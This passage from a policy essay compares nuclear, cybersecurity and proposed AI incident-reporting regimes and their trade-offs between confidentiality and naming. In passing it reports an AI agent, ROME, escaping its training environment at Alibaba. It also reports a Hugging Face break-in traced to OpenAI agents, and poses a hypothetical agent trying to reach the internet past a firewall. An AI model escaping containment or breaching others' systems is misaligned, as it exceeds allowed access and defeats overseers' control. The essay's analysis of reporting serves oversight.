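The Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs the open system. Its long-standing rules require an operator to call within one, four or eight hours of an event, depending on how serious it is. The commission normally posts the notice under the plant's name within about a day. For many events, the operator also files a public written report within 60 days. The report gives the cause, the repairs, the maker and model of any failed part, and similar events at the same plant. The rules cover many near misses, including some failures of safety systems that weren't needed at the time.

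INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other plants, and grades it from 1 (best) to 5. The heads of the other power companies see the grades but the public does not, and the industry's insurer has used them to set premiums. A plant manager with a poor grade can therefore expect pressure from people who understand what it means.

INPO also circulates its own analyses of events, and it gave copies to the commission on the understanding that the commission would not release them. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to obtain them. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold the documents because INPO had volunteered them and did not normally make such material public. The court reasoned in part that forced publication could end such voluntary sharing.

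Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer after the early 1980s. The open notices, INPO, stricter regulation and better training arrived at around the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The combination also missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The plant's owner later admitted that employees had misled the commission about the lid's condition.

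Nuclear operators report near misses under their own names, which suggests that naming does not always suppress such reports. But they have less choice about reporting than Alder, because the commission stations full-time inspectors at each plant who are likely to discover a near miss anyway.

The confidential half would not transfer easily to AI either. INPO works partly because power companies seldom compete for the same customers and all suffer if one plant has an accident, whereas frontier AI developers are direct rivals. The Frontier Model Forum is their closest equivalent to INPO, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear exactly how members use their sharing agreement.

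### Cybersecurity reports and investor notices

American cybersecurity law is moving toward two parallel duties. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) creates the confidential one. Companies in fields such as energy and health care will have to report a serious attack to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

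This duty was not yet in force in November 2026. CISA had missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and the draft had been under White House review since October 1, as Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA, though companies may do so voluntarily.

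The law protects these reports more than any state protects AI incident reports. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use the reports, or drafts that a company wrote only to prepare them, as evidence before any American court or regulator. Plaintiffs can't demand them either. CISA must remove the victim's identity before it shares the information with other companies or the public.

The protection covers only the report, so plaintiffs can still seek emails, logs and any other records that the company would have kept anyway. The law also blocks lawsuits based solely on the act of reporting, according to the text on FindLaw. A customer who lost money in the attack can still sue over the attack.

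Since December 2023, an SEC rule has required listed companies to publish a notice within four business days of deciding that a cyberattack is "material", meaning important to investors. The Attorney General can allow a delay of 30 to 120 days if publication would endanger national security or public safety. Consumer Reports found that companies filed 27 such notices in the first year. Its letter also cites a law firm's finding that later notices described the affected systems and data in more detail.

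Five banking associations want the SEC to abolish the notices. Their joint petition, SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), argues that public notices undermine confidential reporting, come out before the company knows the facts, and discourage staff from writing frankly to one another. It also argues that criminals use the rule for blackmail. Its example is AlphV, a ransomware gang that complained to the SEC in November 2023 that its victim, MeridianLink, had not disclosed the attack. The rule did not take effect until the following month, so MeridianLink did not yet have to comply with it.

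Consumer Reports replies that a threat to reveal an attack loses its force when the company has to reveal it anyway. This is true of clearly material attacks, but a criminal may still have some leverage in the days before a company decides whether an attack is material.

The associations repeated their request in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), partly because CIRCIA reporting was coming. They also objected to the annual descriptions of security programs that listed companies must publish, and conceded that these had become similar across companies. A public document that a lawyer has checked for risk may contain little useful information.

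In January, the SEC's chair had invited such comments by April 13 as part of a general review of disclosure rules (Atkins, 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). As of late 2026, the SEC does not appear to have proposed abolishing the notices. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, promised that CIRCIA's final rule would fit existing requirements (Federal News Network, 2026, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*).

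Nobody can yet observe how the two duties interact, because only one of them is in force. Banks are a partial precedent, since they already report attacks confidentially to their regulators and listed banks must also publish notices. Those regulators would be able to tell whether the notices had made the confidential reports less frank, but nobody seems to have published a comparison.

Legal protection can also expire. A separate law from 2015 shields companies that share information about cyber threats. It lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that a stopgap extended it only until December 11, 2026. Banks and utilities want it extended to 2035. A developer deciding whether to describe its mistakes in writing would want to know that its legal protection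 won't lapse in the next budget dispute.

CIRCIA also differs from the AI laws because the company that reports under it is the victim of the attack. In the payroll case, the victim would be the payroll firm, and Alder would be the company whose agent attacked it. Legislators can easily justify anonymity for a victim, but they would need a different argument for a company in Alder's position.

### Proposals for AI

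GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends compulsory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. The developer would have to plan a fix for each failure, someone would check that the developer carried it out, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. The brief also recommends safe harbors, independent investigations, better tracing of agents and rules on record-keeping.

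These rules would have covered the Hugging Face breach. They also add a check on repairs, which addresses a weakness of the NTSB. But the recommendations leave open whether the public learns the developer's name, and "safe harbor" is ambiguous. It can stop lawsuits over the act of reporting, keep the report out of court, or spare the company a penalty for the incident itself. CIRCIA provides the first two protections, and pilots who report to NASA can get the third. IAPS also favors safe harbors from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. Each added protection should bring in more reports but leaves the people harmed with less recourse.

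In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for the research center CSET, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose three reporting channels based on who knows about an incident: compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from organizations and individuals, and reports from the public and journalists. Every channel would collect the same minimum set of facts, and an independent agency would investigate significant incidents.

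Dixon and Frase found that the two main public databases of AI incidents classified harm so differently that researchers could not easily combine them, a problem the common format is meant to solve. They also concluded that relying on voluntary reports in health care had led to missed incidents and data that nobody could compare. Having several reporting channels would also make it harder for Alder to keep a break-in secret, since the payroll firm could report it too. Dixon and Frase left the question of how to share the data to later work.

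Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who compared AI reporting with NASA's system, answers that question in CircleID with the rule "reports confidential, lessons public". Alder's report would stay with the body that received it, but anyone could read what that body learned from it. Exceptions would have to be narrow, documented, open to review and temporary. The rule works better for a lesson about an open connection than for one about a dangerous model, because naming the model identifies its developer.

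Someone also has to spread the lessons of a public report. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, recalled that an AI agent called ROME got out of its training environment at Alibaba. The company's cloud firewall detected the escape, which the team first took for an ordinary security problem. Alibaba's researchers described it in a long technical paper under their own names, but the press did not pick it up for months. Other developers could have missed the incident even though the account was public and named those involved.

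### Objections from both sides

Developers worry most about lawsuits. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that reports could open companies to litigation. Jeanmarie answered that reports could lower that risk, because a company that took part, learned from others' incidents and made improvements could show a court that it had acted reasonably. Both can be right, since the records would help a developer that acted on a warning and hurt one that ignored it. A rule that keeps the report itself out of court, as CIRCIA's does, would address much of Thierer's concern without hiding the underlying facts from the people harmed.

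Thierer also warned that sweeping requirements could burden companies and produce little useful information, and preferred to concentrate on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. The states' laws take roughly that approach, but they did not cover the best-known incident of the year. Requiring a short form for near misses, and a longer one only if the authority asks, would burden developers less than Thierer fears and still cover events below the states' threshold.

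Early publication can also spread mistakes, as the banks argue. OpenAI had to correct its first statement about the Hugging Face breach within a week. But the correction did little visible damage, and the NTSB handles the same problem by labeling its early accounts preliminary. Developers have a stronger case for limiting who sees technical details. The Frontier Model Forum wants information to reach "the right sets of actors", and a working method for breaking into computers should go to fewer people than news of the break-in.

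Supporters of full publication object that confidentiality protects the wrong people. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, told Bloomberg Government that when companies hide a security failure, only the hackers know about it. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argued that without good government statistics, the public will blame careful companies for harm done by careless ones. Naming companies would help the careful ones, at least if readers could also see how much each company uses its agents and how hard it looks for failures.

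Flores's objection to immunity is persuasive against sparing a developer all consequences for a break-in that harmed somebody. It is less persuasive against protecting a report about a failed login. The public loses little from that protection, because it would probably never have heard about the failed login otherwise.

Some supporters of publication would argue that companies should have to report near misses, with heavy penalties if they don't. That can work only if someone can check whether companies comply, and the threat of fines can also discourage voluntary reports, as Wei and Heim warn.

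### Two incidents under each arrangement

An outside victim announced the Hugging Face breach. The table shows how each arrangement would have applied if it had been in force in July 2026, with time counted from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in.

| Arrangement | Public knows after a week | Public knows after a year | Public never learns officially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity tiers, if the breach counts as serious | OpenAI's name and a first account | The cause and the repairs | The most dangerous technical details |
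| Severity tiers, if it does not | Only what the companies announce | The lessons, without names | That OpenAI was responsible |
| Delayed naming | An account without OpenAI's name, which readers could probably guess | OpenAI's name | The most dangerous technical details |
| Independent investigation | Both names, and that investigators have started work | The main facts; perhaps not yet the findings | Trade secrets and some raw logs |
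| Nuclear model | OpenAI's name and a short notice | A named report on cause and repairs | How other developers rate OpenAI's safety |
| Cybersecurity model | Only what the companies announce, as neither was listed | Perhaps an anonymized warning | Any report that Hugging Face made to CISA |
| Reports confidential, lessons public | Perhaps an urgent warning without names | The lessons, without names | That OpenAI was responsible |

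The second row is plausible. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, so tiers like Jeanmarie's might have left the breach to voluntary reporting. The public would have learned OpenAI's name under any of these arrangements, because Hugging Face's investigators had found traces of an OpenAI server. The arrangements differ in how soon an official account of the cause appears and whether OpenAI writes it.

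For the second case, suppose one of Alder's agents finds a faulty setting during a test and tries to reach the internet. A second firewall blocks it, and an engineer stops the run. Nobody outside Alder notices anything. If Alder reports it where the arrangement provides for that:

| Arrangement | Public knows after a week | Public knows after a year | Public never learns officially |
|---|---|---|---|
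| Severity tiers | Nothing | The lesson, without names | Alder's name |
| Delayed naming | An account without Alder's name | Alder's name | The agent's exact method, if it is still dangerous |
| Independent investigation | Probably nothing | Named findings, if investigators take the case | Everything, if they do not |
| Nuclear model | Alder's name and a short notice, if a failed safeguard counts | A named report on cause and repairs | How other developers rate Alder's safety |
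| Cybersecurity model | Nothing | Nothing | Everything, because no victim exists to report it |
| Reports confidential, lessons public | Perhaps an urgent warning without names | The lesson, without names | Alder's name |

The nuclear model and delayed naming look best in this table, but they also give Alder the most reason to file nothing. With a 0.05 chance of discovery, the fine for silence would have to exceed 380 before Alder would file a report that leads to naming after a year. Even with no fine, Alder would file a confidential report that courts can't use. The alternative is to put inspectors inside the company, which is the other half of the nuclear system. Inspectors could make silence riskier than a named report.
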